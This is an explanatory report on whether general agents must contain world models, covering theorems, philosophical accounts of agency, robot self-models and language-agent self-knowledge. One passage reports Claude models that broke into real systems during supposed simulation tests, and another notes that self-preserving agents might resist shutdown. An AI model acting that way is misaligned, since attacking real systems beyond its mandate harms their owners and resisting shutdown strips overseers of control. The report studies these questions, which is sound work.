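The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling the drawer with the cup in front of it causes a spill with probability 0.3, and the arm can always mop up, refill the cup and put it back. A researcher gives the arm the goal of either pressing the green button and then pulling the drawer ten times with at most k spills, or pressing the red button and then pulling it ten times with more than k spills. The buttons only commit the arm to one option.

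| k | Chance of at most k spills | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

As the researcher raises k, an optimal arm switches to green at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. An arm with δ = 0.5 may press the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half the other's, as it is at k = 2 and k = 3. Its switch could therefore come at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. More pulls narrow the range. The researcher repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome, without having to look inside the arm.

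Each pull adds two subgoals, getting into position and obtaining a particular result, so a depth of 101 corresponds to 50 pulls. The bound then gives these values:

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that fails often must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. But in the last row, the permitted error is larger than the probability. An agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions, which is a serious gap if the accident is a broken cup.

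A broken cup also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. Nobody can return to the state in which the cup was whole, so the arm cannot make its 50 attempts.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to agents that only have to achieve something in the next step. Suppose the arm must choose the action most likely to leave the table dry. It only has to rank a careful pull above a yank, so it would make the same choice whether their chances of success were 95% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Even perfect choices of this kind put no limits on any individual transition probability.

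The older "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) has a similar weakness. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the theorem is just a deterministic policy, which may take the same action in every state. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that anything that controls a system must contain a model of that system.

To test their procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error for some of these settings.

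| Greatest goal depth used | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates still improved with training much as the theorem would predict. Using goals deeper than 50 improved the estimates only a little, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

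How good these figures are depends on which transitions the average includes. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so an estimate of zero for every transition would have an average error of only 0.05. If the average includes only outcomes with nonzero probability, of which there were at most five per action, the same estimate would have an average error of at least 0.2.

A larger limitation is that all the agents had learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that questioning an agent can recover a world model that researchers already know is there. It does not test the more interesting prediction that the same questions would recover a world model from an agent trained without an explicit one.

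### Chance and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The extended theorem requires δ to be below 0.5, because at δ = 0.5 an agent could toss a coin to choose a button every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also loosens the bound, which for P = 0.5 and 50 attempts rises from 0.07 to 0.11 at δ = 0, and from 0.09 to 0.18 at δ = 0.4.

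Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most 25 spills in 50 pulls" covers an enormous number of possible sequences, and the original proof has to list them all as alternatives. The new proof compares only two sequences at a time. If an optimal arm aims for one spill rather than four consecutive dry pulls, then P ≥ (1 − P)⁴, so P is at least 0.28. If it aims for three consecutive dry pulls rather than one spill, P is at most 0.32. These two choices are enough to locate the true value of 0.3 quite precisely.

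The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose an arm with no working sensors has the goal of causing at most three spills in ten pulls. If it moves at random, it will eventually have pulled the drawer ten times with the cup in front of it, without detecting any of this. The goals have no deadline, so moving at random is an optimal way to pursue them. Only the first choice, between the two buttons, requires knowledge.

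Cifuentes acknowledges that this result is counterintuitive and attributes it to goals that refer to the real states instead of the agent's observations. The result does not hold in general when goals refer to observations, and it might also fail under a time penalty.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses the more realistic case, in which the tests concern what the agent will observe after a series of actions. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so success at these tests does not reveal the transition function. But it does require a memory that separates histories with different implications for the tests. An arm that taps the cup must end up in a different internal state after a dull sound than after a bright one, if its goals depend enough on whether the cup is full. If none of its goals depend on this, it can treat the two histories alike.

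Nayebi's version also requires the agent to do well only on average, not on every goal, but it permits some error however deep the goals are. Even a perfect transition function leaves some "what if" questions open. Suppose pulling and pushing the drawer each cause a spill half the time, and the arm has just pulled it and spilled the cup. Pushing would also have spilled the cup if the cause was that the cup was wobbly, but would have had only a 50% chance of spilling it if the two outcomes are independent. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

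### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues presented their theorem at a conference under the title *General agents need world models* (2025) and later changed "need" to "contain". The new title is better because the theorem is about information in the policy. As they make clear, the theorem does not show that an agent uses a model to plan, or support any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

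A simple table could satisfy the conditions that the proof relies on. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 50 attempts at each, the table would have to list about 100,000 button presses, plus 400 entries for how to get from any state to any other. An agent that only looked up answers in this table would pass every test. It would contain the transition probabilities, encoded very inefficiently in the presses, but it would not predict anything before acting.

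*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a forum post about when capable systems must have the internal structure of an agent, therefore gives "no credit" to theorems that establish only equivalent behaviour. That judgment is right about internal structure, but too harsh if the question is what an agent must have learned. An agent that handles a vast range of goals would need an impossibly large lookup table, so it presumably computes its choices from something more compact. This is a plausible argument for an internal model, but it goes beyond the theorem. Testing it requires examining the inside of the network, for example with probes combined with interventions.

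In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the goals feel "unnatural" and have to be expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. They ask instead how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward reveals about its environment. For n states and m actions, with every possible environment equally likely before the policy is known, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, because there are mⁿ policies and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

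With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, whereas a complete transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. So an agent that does one thing perfectly may contain very little of a world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent between these extremes, one that reliably achieves a limited set of intended outcomes, must encode a model of the actions relevant to those outcomes but need not model everything else.

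A model can predict an agent's experience accurately and still omit what would happen if the agent behaved differently. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, illustrate this with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, and the other leaves it alone and gives a noisy reading of it. An agent could keep taking readings forever, so a model that covers every possible behaviour must distinguish infinitely many degrees of confidence about the bit's value. If the agent always resets the bit after one or two readings, a finite model predicts everything that will actually happen. Similarly, a model for a robot that always moves the cup before opening the drawer can omit what happens if the robot doesn't move the cup first.

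The conclusion by Richens and colleagues that there is no "model-free path" to general agents is misleading if it refers to training. If an agent trained without an explicit model becomes general enough, the theorem implies that its policy encodes a world model that no engineer had to design. The theorem therefore challenges Brooks's view as a claim about what general agents can do without, but not as advice about what to build into them. Harwood and colleagues likewise note that Brooks's criticism of hand-designed representations leaves room for implicit ones.

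Richens and colleagues also hope that people will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Their procedure would need much more development first. An environment with a million distinct states and five actions has five trillion transitions to ask about, and real environments, such as kitchens, have no ready-made list of states.

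### A model without a goal

A system can also have a world model without being an agent. Genie can generate a kitchen and show what follows when the user knocks over a cup, but nothing in the generator favors a dry table over a wet one. *Human Cognition in Machines* (Rupprecht, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts world models by cognitive function, identifies motivation and self-monitoring as the two most neglected functions. It finds that current world models have no motivation beyond reward signals that people write by hand.

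A hand-written reward might still be enough for agency, since a chess program's goal also comes from its designers. That depends on what agency requires, which philosophers disagree about. Their accounts differ on which of these systems count as agents: a video generator such as Genie, a planner such as RoboJEPA that searches for actions leading to a goal picture, and a language agent that books train tickets.

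Daniel Dennett's account is the most permissive. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour. Treating a pocket calculator this way adds nothing, because we can already predict its behaviour from its design. The approach works well for the language agent, because if we assume the agent wants the cheapest ticket on Friday, we can predict many of its clicks across different websites.

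It also partly works for the planner. Someone who attributes the goal of matching the picture to the planner can predict that it will move the cup left, and that it will change direction if given another picture. But they could not predict from that goal that a planner would stop behind a wall with an open doorway nearby. Explaining that failure requires knowing how the planner measures distance.

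With a video generator, the intentional stance applies most naturally to what appears in the video. If a generated person opens one drawer after another, it is easy to predict their behavior by assuming they are looking for a spoon, but that goal belongs to the character. The generator itself could be said to have the goal of producing a likely next frame, just as some philosophers say that language models have the goal of producing likely text. This sets a very low standard for agency, and attributing the goal helps us predict little that we couldn't predict from a description of the generator's training.

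In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin ties agency to how a system learned. He starts from Fred Dretske's criterion that an agent learns to produce outputs selectively in response to its inputs. Image classifiers and spam filters meet this criterion, although they do not seem to be agents. Butlin therefore distinguishes between two types of training. Reinforcement learning gives rise to goals because it favors outputs that lead to useful inputs later on, whereas supervised learning only compares outputs with given answers and so does not produce goals.

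On this account, a generator trained only to match recorded video is not an agent. A language model becomes an agent when developers train it by rewarding completed tasks, but prompting a text predictor to behave like an agent is not enough. Generators trained on their own earlier outputs are a borderline case. Each frame can affect how well the model does on later frames, so training is sensitive to some effects of the model's outputs. But those effects are confined to the model's own video, which is still judged by how well it matches a recording.

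The planner is harder to classify. RoboJEPA's network learned only to predict, so its training gave it no goals in Butlin's sense. Yet once engineers add the search, the system moves the cup because it predicts that the result will match the picture. Butlin has also argued that reinforcement learners which search ahead with a model can act for reasons, a richer form of agency than the minimal one. RoboJEPA also searches ahead with a model, so it would be odd if its training alone ruled out even minimal agency. A defender of the training criterion could reply that the goal belongs to the person who supplied the picture, but someone sent to fetch a spoon also gets the goal from another person and is still acting.

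Leonard Dung avoids a single dividing line by describing agency along several dimensions. Applied to the three systems, they give roughly these profiles:

| Dimension | Video generator | Planner with a goal picture | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of goals | None, or only accurate prediction | Strong, for one picture at a time | Strong, if it keeps to the task |
| Autonomy | Very low | Low: a person supplies each goal | Higher: it sets its own subgoals |
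| Direct effect on the world | Very little | Moves objects | Acts through software |
| Long-term planning | None | A few seconds | Many steps |
| Acting for reasons | No | Arguably, since predicted effects determine its choice | Disputed, since its stated reasons may not be the real ones |

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed control, in which an animal chooses an action based on its expected outcome and how much the animal currently values that outcome. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Similarly, a policy trained by reward to open drawers may keep opening them when the task changes, while a planner given a picture of a new goal immediately searches for actions that would achieve it. High-level pursuit of goals therefore seems to require some model of what actions lead to, even if minimal agency does not.

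The language agent may have such a model, though not in one place. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language agents as partial and usually spread over prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code. If so, the candidate for agency is the whole system, and two agents that use the same language model can differ in how far ahead they plan and how much they can affect.

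### Agents that have to keep themselves going

A more demanding tradition ties agency to life. Organisms act to maintain themselves, and things matter to them because they can fail to do so. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for machines, but its working definition of an agent is thin, as anything that registers observations, maps them to actions by a policy, and carries out those actions. The planner and the language agent both meet this definition. The generator does not, because it produces pictures in response to inputs without observing an environment and acting in it.

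On this view, current systems mostly lack vulnerability and mortality. An organism's senses, limbs and decision-making are part of the world, so the world can damage them, and in some states the organism can no longer act or recover. The paper proposes giving artificial agents a drive to avoid such states and keep their options open. It measures options as *empowerment*, which is how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. For example, an arm that can reliably bring about eight different states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a broken arm has none.

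Neither the planner nor the language agent meets this standard in its usual form. RoboJEPA's search does not account for strain on the gripper unless the resulting damage appears in the final predicted state. A language agent depends on servers that people power and repair, and finishing its task usually does nothing to keep it running.

Self-maintenance may be a better test of whether anything matters to a system than of whether the system is an agent. A firefighter who enters a collapsing building to save someone is an agent, even though the action threatens their own survival. Bacteria maintain themselves and swim toward food by comparing its current concentration with that of a moment earlier. This comparison is hardly a world model in the sense of a simulator. Requiring self-maintenance for agency would therefore exclude some systems that plan with detailed models and include some organisms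 that have almost none.

Christov-Moore and colleagues nevertheless think that mortal agents need world models to survive for long in complicated surroundings, because they have to predict whether an action will leave them able to act again. Richens and colleagues make a similar suggestion about evolution, that animals which must succeed on the first attempt, perhaps because a mistake would kill them, need an accurate model. Their theorem does not establish this, because it assumes that an agent can reach every state from every other, which is not true of an animal that can die.

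## How a model represents the agent that uses it

An agent that can be damaged has to predict how its actions will affect itself as well as the objects it handles. Most of the world models described so far leave out the effects on the agent. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) takes the action as an external input, so a model of a kitchen can predict what happens when a drawer is pulled without representing the agent that chose to pull it.

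This is usually enough for comparing plans. It is not enough for predicting what will actually happen, because that depends on what the agent will choose:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose a person asks the arm whether the drawer will be open in a minute. A perfect transition function gives the result of every possible movement, but the answer also requires π, the arm's own policy.

Many models also assume that the body carries out each commanded action. RoboJEPA usually computes the arm's next position by adding the commanded movement to the current position, so the predicted arm keeps moving even if a motor jams. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a model for a physical agent should track the condition of the agent's sensors and motors, because it cannot assume they are fixed and reliable. They say the model should also track the stability of the current policy and the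 uncertainty of its own predictions.

An agent such as the robot arm may represent four things about itself: its body (where the elbow goes when a joint turns), its own effects (whether the cup moved because the gripper hit it), its abilities (whether it can get the drawer open) and its situation (whether the kitchen is real or simulated). *Self Model for Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges such capacities on a single ladder with six levels, from no self-representation to full self-awareness. The capacities can develop in different orders, though a ladder suggests a fixed one. A planner can learn what it is able to do without an explicit model of its own shape, and a robot can model its shape to within millimetres without representing its abilities.

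### Learning the shape of one's own body

In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors. After each movement, a program generated 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the sensor readings so far. It then chose the next movement by finding the one for which the candidates' predictions differed most. The program inferred the right structure more often this way than with the same number of random movements. After 16 rounds, it used the best candidate to devise a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the same process inferred that the leg was shorter and produced a new gait.

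Later systems learn a model of the robot's body from cameras. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, moved a robot arm at random in front of five depth cameras. They trained a network F(x, q) to give the distance from any point x to the arm's surface at joint angles q. The distance is zero on the surface, so a planner can detect a collision by evaluating F at points on an obstacle. In simulation, the planner proposed 95 paths that it predicted would avoid a block, and 92 did.

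The same network can help diagnose damage. The researchers unplugged a motor so that its joint stayed at 90° whatever the command. A program then took a single 3D image of the arm and searched for the angles q at which F best matched its shape. The inferred angle for that joint was always about 90°, which identified the broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles agreed with the commands but the arm's shape did not match the model's prediction, so the body itself must have changed. Adapting the model took 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training. Collecting the observations, at roughly eight seconds each, would take another seven minutes.

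Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the depth cameras with one ordinary camera. After they fitted a bent link to the robot arm, they retrained the model on new images, and its predictions matched the arm's shape again. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a walking robot with a first-person camera. After researchers replaced one of its hind legs with a damaged one, the robot recovered its forward gait in a similar way.

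These methods perform better in laboratory conditions than in less controlled ones. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, image noise and cluttered backgrounds impaired shape prediction, movement planning and recovery from damage, although cleaning up the images restored most of the performance. A model can also match the camera image well but put the joints in the wrong place. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, therefore also measured the position of the arm's tip in a few poses and used these measurements to calculate the axis of each joint. On a real six-axis arm, their model's median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated model based on the arm's nominal design.

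A damaged robot can also recover without a body model, by adjusting its policy until it works again. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), such methods often rely on the assumption that the damaged robot still behaves much like a simulation of the intact one. A robot that relearns its body model can handle larger changes and keep using general planning methods.

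These body models are separate from the world model. *EgoAgent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in one network, trained on first-person video that includes 221 hours from a dataset with recorded 3D body poses. The network predicts the camera wearer's next pose from the views and poses so far, then predicts the next view from that pose, so it generates the action itself. In short training runs, leaving out pose prediction lowered the network's accuracy at identifying the next view from 37.8% to 34.9%. Leaving out view prediction raised the average error in joint position only from 14.5 to 14.7 centimetres, so learning to predict poses helped with views more than the reverse. However, the network predicts the actions of the person wearing the camera, and has no body of its own to represent.

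### Telling one's own effects from other changes

In the usual account, an agent recognizes its own effects by using its model to predict the observation ô(a) that will result from a command a, then comparing this with the actual observation o. Jiang and colleagues propose this comparison for robots. Suppose the arm nudges the cup and predicts that it will slide 3 centimetres, with a typical error of 0.3 centimetres. The arm can attribute a slide of 3.2 centimetres to itself, but if the cup slides 8 centimetres, something else probably contributed.

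A match is not enough, though, because some changes are predictable whatever the agent does. The second hand of a kitchen clock moves exactly as expected, but the arm has nothing to do with it. The agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing:

effect of the action = ô(a) − ô(no action)

This difference is 3 centimetres for the cup and zero for the clock. A model that predicts the same future for every action would attribute no effects to the agent, so an agent can recognize its own effects only if its model is sensitive to interventions, as planning also requires.

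A mismatch between what a model predicts and what it observes can have several causes. If a cup slides 8 centimetres, further than the model predicted, a person may have pushed it, the cup may be lighter than the model assumed, or the arm may have moved further than commanded. Using several sensors helps to separate these cases. If the force sensor registered no contact, the arm did not push the cup. If the joint sensors show that the arm overshot, the error is in the body or its controller, and retraining the model of the cup would be a mistake.

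To use vision for this, a robot must first pick out its own body in the picture. At three to five months, infants can detect the match between the limb movements they feel and the ones they see. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to use the same kind of match. Their robot had 29 joints, and a fixed camera showed it next to either a person or an identical robot. Nobody labelled which figure was which. The system learned from the fact that the robot's joint angles at a given moment should fit one of the outlines in the picture from that moment, but probably none of those in a picture from another moment.

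It chose the right figure 99.7% of the time in real scenes with a person, and 99.5% of the time in simulated scenes with an identical robot, where appearance could not help. Given the picture and the joint angles, GPT-5.5 scored 43% on the real scenes and 62% on the simulated ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 63% and 59%. Guessing between the two figures would score 50%. Both models have since been replaced, and neither was trained on the task, so the comparison shows only that general training on images and text had not given them this ability.

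The researchers then used the chosen outlines to train a 3D model of the robot's body. It was as accurate as one trained on perfect labels, and its overlap with the true shape was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The overlap fell to 0.87 when they deliberately mislabelled 10% of the pictures, and to 0.11 when they mislabelled half. Using the body model, the real robot came within 10 centimetres of a small lamp, which counted as success, in 44 of 50 trials. It also reached through a round hole in a board in 10 of 14 settings.

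This system can identify the robot's body but can't tell what caused it to move. If somebody lifted the robot's arm, the joint sensors would register the new angles and the outline would still match. To detect that the movement came from outside, the robot would have to compare it with its own commands.

### Predicting what one's own planner can do

Knowing the length of an arm does not settle whether the arm can open a blocked drawer. Hierarchical planners often fail for this reason, because the upper level proposes subgoals that the lower level cannot reach. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, a paper from November, argue that the upper level should not predict how the world evolves. It should predict where its own lower-level planner will end up. They call this predictor a self-model, and note that in robotics the word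 usually means a model of the body. Their system, RS-JEPA, computes

ẑ′ = P(z, g, k)

Here z is the present latent state, g is a subgoal and k is the level in the hierarchy. The output ẑ′ is the median of the states that the planner one level down reaches when it pursues g from z. To plan, the upper level searches for a sequence of up to three subgoals, predicts the state in which each pursuit will end, and scores the last state by its distance from the goal. It then passes the first subgoal to the level below. The lowest level searches for actions using an ordinary world model, a version of V-JEPA 2-AC.

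One of the real tasks, in which a cup stands in front of a closed drawer, is almost the same as this report's running example. Suppose the goal is to open the drawer by 15 centimetres, but if the lower-level planner pulls immediately, the drawer gets stuck against the cup after 1 centimetre. A self-model that has learned this predicts that pulling immediately will leave the drawer 14 centimetres short of the goal. It also predicts that the planner can move the cup aside and then open the drawer fully. Moving the cup first therefore gets the better score.

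An optimistic self-model removes this advantage. He and colleagues write the predicted end of a plan with M subgoals as

ẑ_M = g_M + Δ(ẑ_{M−1}, g_M)

where Δ is the difference between the subgoal and the state that the self-model predicts the planner will reach. If the self-model always predicts success, Δ is zero and only the last subgoal affects the score. "Open the drawer" then looks as good as "move the cup, then open the drawer", and the planner picks the shorter plan. He and colleagues prove that a hierarchy of any depth then behaves like a planner with no hierarchy at all. The proof assumes a perfect world model, an exact search and a world without chance.

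RS-JEPA starts out this way. Its first training examples come from human demonstrations, in which the "subgoal" is a state that the demonstration later reached, so every subgoal appears reachable. To correct this, the system attempts tasks and records the starting state, the subgoal and the state it actually reached. A failed pull on the drawer becomes an example of a subgoal it did not reach. The system also stores the attempt a second time, with the state it reached as the subgoal, because the attempt showed that it can reach that state.

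The search tends to select subgoals whose results the self-model overestimates, so actually attempting them corrects the self-model where its errors are largest. Imagined attempts do not provide this correction, because their results repeat the world-model errors that the lowest level's search has exploited.

He and colleagues tested the system's parts on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-stage tasks. The gap in the last column is the average distance in latent space between the predicted and actual result of a pursuit.

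| Version | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| RS-JEPA after practice | 50.7% | 0.20 |
| Typical reachable subgoal, with no self-model to score it | 38.6% | 0.30 |
| Self-model trained on imagined attempts | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| Upper level predicts the world instead | 27.4% | 0.41 |
| RS-JEPA before practice | 11.5% | 0.50 |

As the proof about optimism would suggest, RS-JEPA did no better before practice than flat planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, which scored 11.6%. The second row shows that much of the later gain comes from proposing states that the planner has reached before. Choosing among these states with the self-model adds another 12 percentage points.

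Each added level also extended the distance at which the planner succeeds half the time, from 27 steps with no upper level to 61, 109 and 179 with one, two and three. In the idealized theory, a level with three subgoals triples this distance, but in practice each level almost doubled it. The full system needed about 1,400 model evaluations per decision, compared with 25,600 for flat planning.

The robot experiments used an arm with two cameras and goals given as pictures. RS-JEPA practised for 360 episodes, while its rivals used the same number of their own to retrain their world models. H-JEPA has three levels of world models, and Metro-WM takes its subgoals from stored images of earlier experience. Each number is the successes in 20 trials:

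| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | H-JEPA | Metro-WM | RS-JEPA before practice | RS-JEPA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cups | 13 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Open a drawer blocked by a cup | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Take a cube out of a closed drawer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Put three objects on a plate | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Put two rings on a peg in order | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Insert a peg with smaller movements | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
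| Total out of 120 | 24 | 36 | 43 | 26 | 64 |

Practice made little difference to stacking cups, which requires no detour. It helped most with the blocked drawer, the rings, the cube and the peg. The robot could see the cube through its transparent drawer, whereas it would have to represent the spoon without seeing it.

The peg task most clearly separates ability from knowledge of the world. In this task, He and colleagues halved the largest movement the arm could make in one step, then gave every method two more rounds of practice. The same movement still had the same effect, so a world model had nothing to relearn, but some subgoals were now out of reach. In 20 trials each, RS-JEPA succeeded 11 times, Metro-WM 3 times, and H-JEPA, the best rival on this task, 5 times. The difference between 11 and 5 could be due to chance, but the overall lead of 64 to 43 is much less likely to be.

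RS-JEPA represents its abilities only coarsely. If a planner reaches a subgoal 55% of the time, the median result is success, so the self-model predicts success even though almost half the attempts fail. The system penalizes uncertainty, but it measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several outputs of the network, which mainly reflects a lack of experience. It also represents where the arm ends up but not why, so it cannot distinguish a weak motor from a slippery cup.

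### What language agents know about their situation

A language agent can represent facts about its policy and circumstances, even though it has no body to represent. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of risky choices that the training data never described as risky. Afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. They had some access to their own policy, π, which an ordinary world model leaves out.

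Such reports could still be guesses based on text about AI. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding a concept's activity pattern to a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's answer. Claude usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if Lindsey had also added the word's activity pattern beforehand. This resembles comparing an outcome with a stored command. The ability was unreliable, but the answers depended on the model's internal state.

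Whether a model knows that its actions have real consequences is a separate question. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about Claude models that had broken into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

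A hypothetical calculation shows why the instruction did not settle whether the targets were real. If a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds evidence 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds that its targets are real rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three. A far smaller probability would be reason enough not to attack. An agent therefore needs to revise its model of its situation and let the revised model affect what it does.

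### Whether any of this is a self

The word "self" covers much more than predicting where a gripper will land. Even Othello-GPT represents its board in terms of "mine" and "yours", but "mine" refers to the player about to move, not to the network. The philosopher Ma, in *Embodiment without Body* (2025), divides the sense of owning a body into two. *Functional* ownership is behaviour, such as telling one's body from its surroundings, using it well, adapting to damage and perhaps protecting it. *Phenomenal* ownership is the feeling that this body is mine.

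Ma argues that a virtual body could be enough for functional ownership, and perhaps for phenomenal ownership. In the rubber hand illusion, people watch a fake hand being stroked while they feel strokes on their own hidden hand, and many come to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Similar experiments have produced this feeling with virtual bodies. Ma concludes that a body, for this purpose, is a boundary through which an agent and its world interact, and that the feeling of owning it comes from combining several senses. An AI system could combine vision, touch and language in the same way, using a self-model to represent the boundary and a world model to represent what lies outside it.

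The argument is fairly convincing for functional ownership, which some robots already have in part. The humanoid distinguishes its body from an identical one, and the arm with the unplugged motor could locate the fault. The argument is much weaker for phenomenal ownership, because everyone who experiences the rubber hand illusion already feels that they own a body. The experiments show that this feeling can shift to a new object, but not that combining the same signals would create it in a system that has never had it. Ma acknowledges that the gap between the two kinds of ownership remains a significant challenge.

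Ma also considers an agent with only one sense, in a world that contains nothing that other senses could detect. That sense fits the world perfectly, yet the agent does not obviously own a body. Ma replies that ownership depends on how the agent organizes its information, including whether it separates changes it caused from other changes, so even one sense might be enough. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the role of multi-modality in the original argument, because several senses would then make ownership richer and more robust but would not produce it.

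The opposing view is that a self requires a body that can be harmed. On this view, a robot's body model is just another map, because nothing is at stake for the robot if the map is wrong. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who provide much of the argument, suggest that feeling is based on predicted changes in an agent's chances of remaining able to act. The agent would feel a rising risk of losing that ability as bad and a falling risk as good. Its self-model would then predict states that matter to it, as well as its geometry.

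They do not, however, require a physical body. They propose simulations in which an agent's sensors wear out, its motors weaken and even its policy can be damaged. The agent must be unable to recover from some states by its own efforts. Simulations that restart the agent after a failed training episode, as is usual, do not meet this condition because they make every failure temporary.

A physical body does not guarantee vulnerability in the relevant sense, because engineers can copy a robot's policy and install it in a new arm. Those who think a physical body matters can object that in a simulation the programmer decides what counts as harm and can always restore a saved copy. But a simulated agent that nobody restores might be more vulnerable in this sense than a robot whose policy is backed up.

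It is also unclear where such a self would end. Christov-Moore and colleagues draw its boundary around whatever the agent can reliably control and coordinate with, so it can grow to include other agents. This would help explain why people treat familiar tools as part of their bodies, but by the same standard a drawer that always slides smoothly might also count as part of the body. They hope that an agent with wide boundaries would care for others. In one experiment they cite, though, agents helped a partner only when its needs formed part of their own drive, not when they could merely observe its condition, so vulnerability alone did not produce care. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being switched off.

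## Whether learned representations refer to the world

A robot's model of a kitchen, or of its own arm, consists of numbers. Researchers can match a pattern of these numbers with a cup because they can also see the cup, but it is harder to show that the pattern is about the cup independently of anyone's interpretation. Resemblance alone does not make one thing represent another. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* recounts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill. Similarly, Genie might generate a kitchen that looks just like a real one without representing that particular kitchen. A representation's *content* is what it is about, and *grounding* is whatever makes it about that thing rather than merely similar to it.

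### The dictionary and the room

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised the issue for programs that manipulate symbols purely by their shapes. His example is learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since cryptologists do something similar by drawing on what they know of languages and the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature to study. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position to that person.

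Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. A neural network would learn which visual features distinguish horses from other things, and "horse" would name whatever has those features. If "stripes" were connected to the senses in a similar way, someone who had never seen a zebra could recognize one from the definition "a zebra is a horse with stripes." Today's image encoders do much of what Harnad wanted from such a network.

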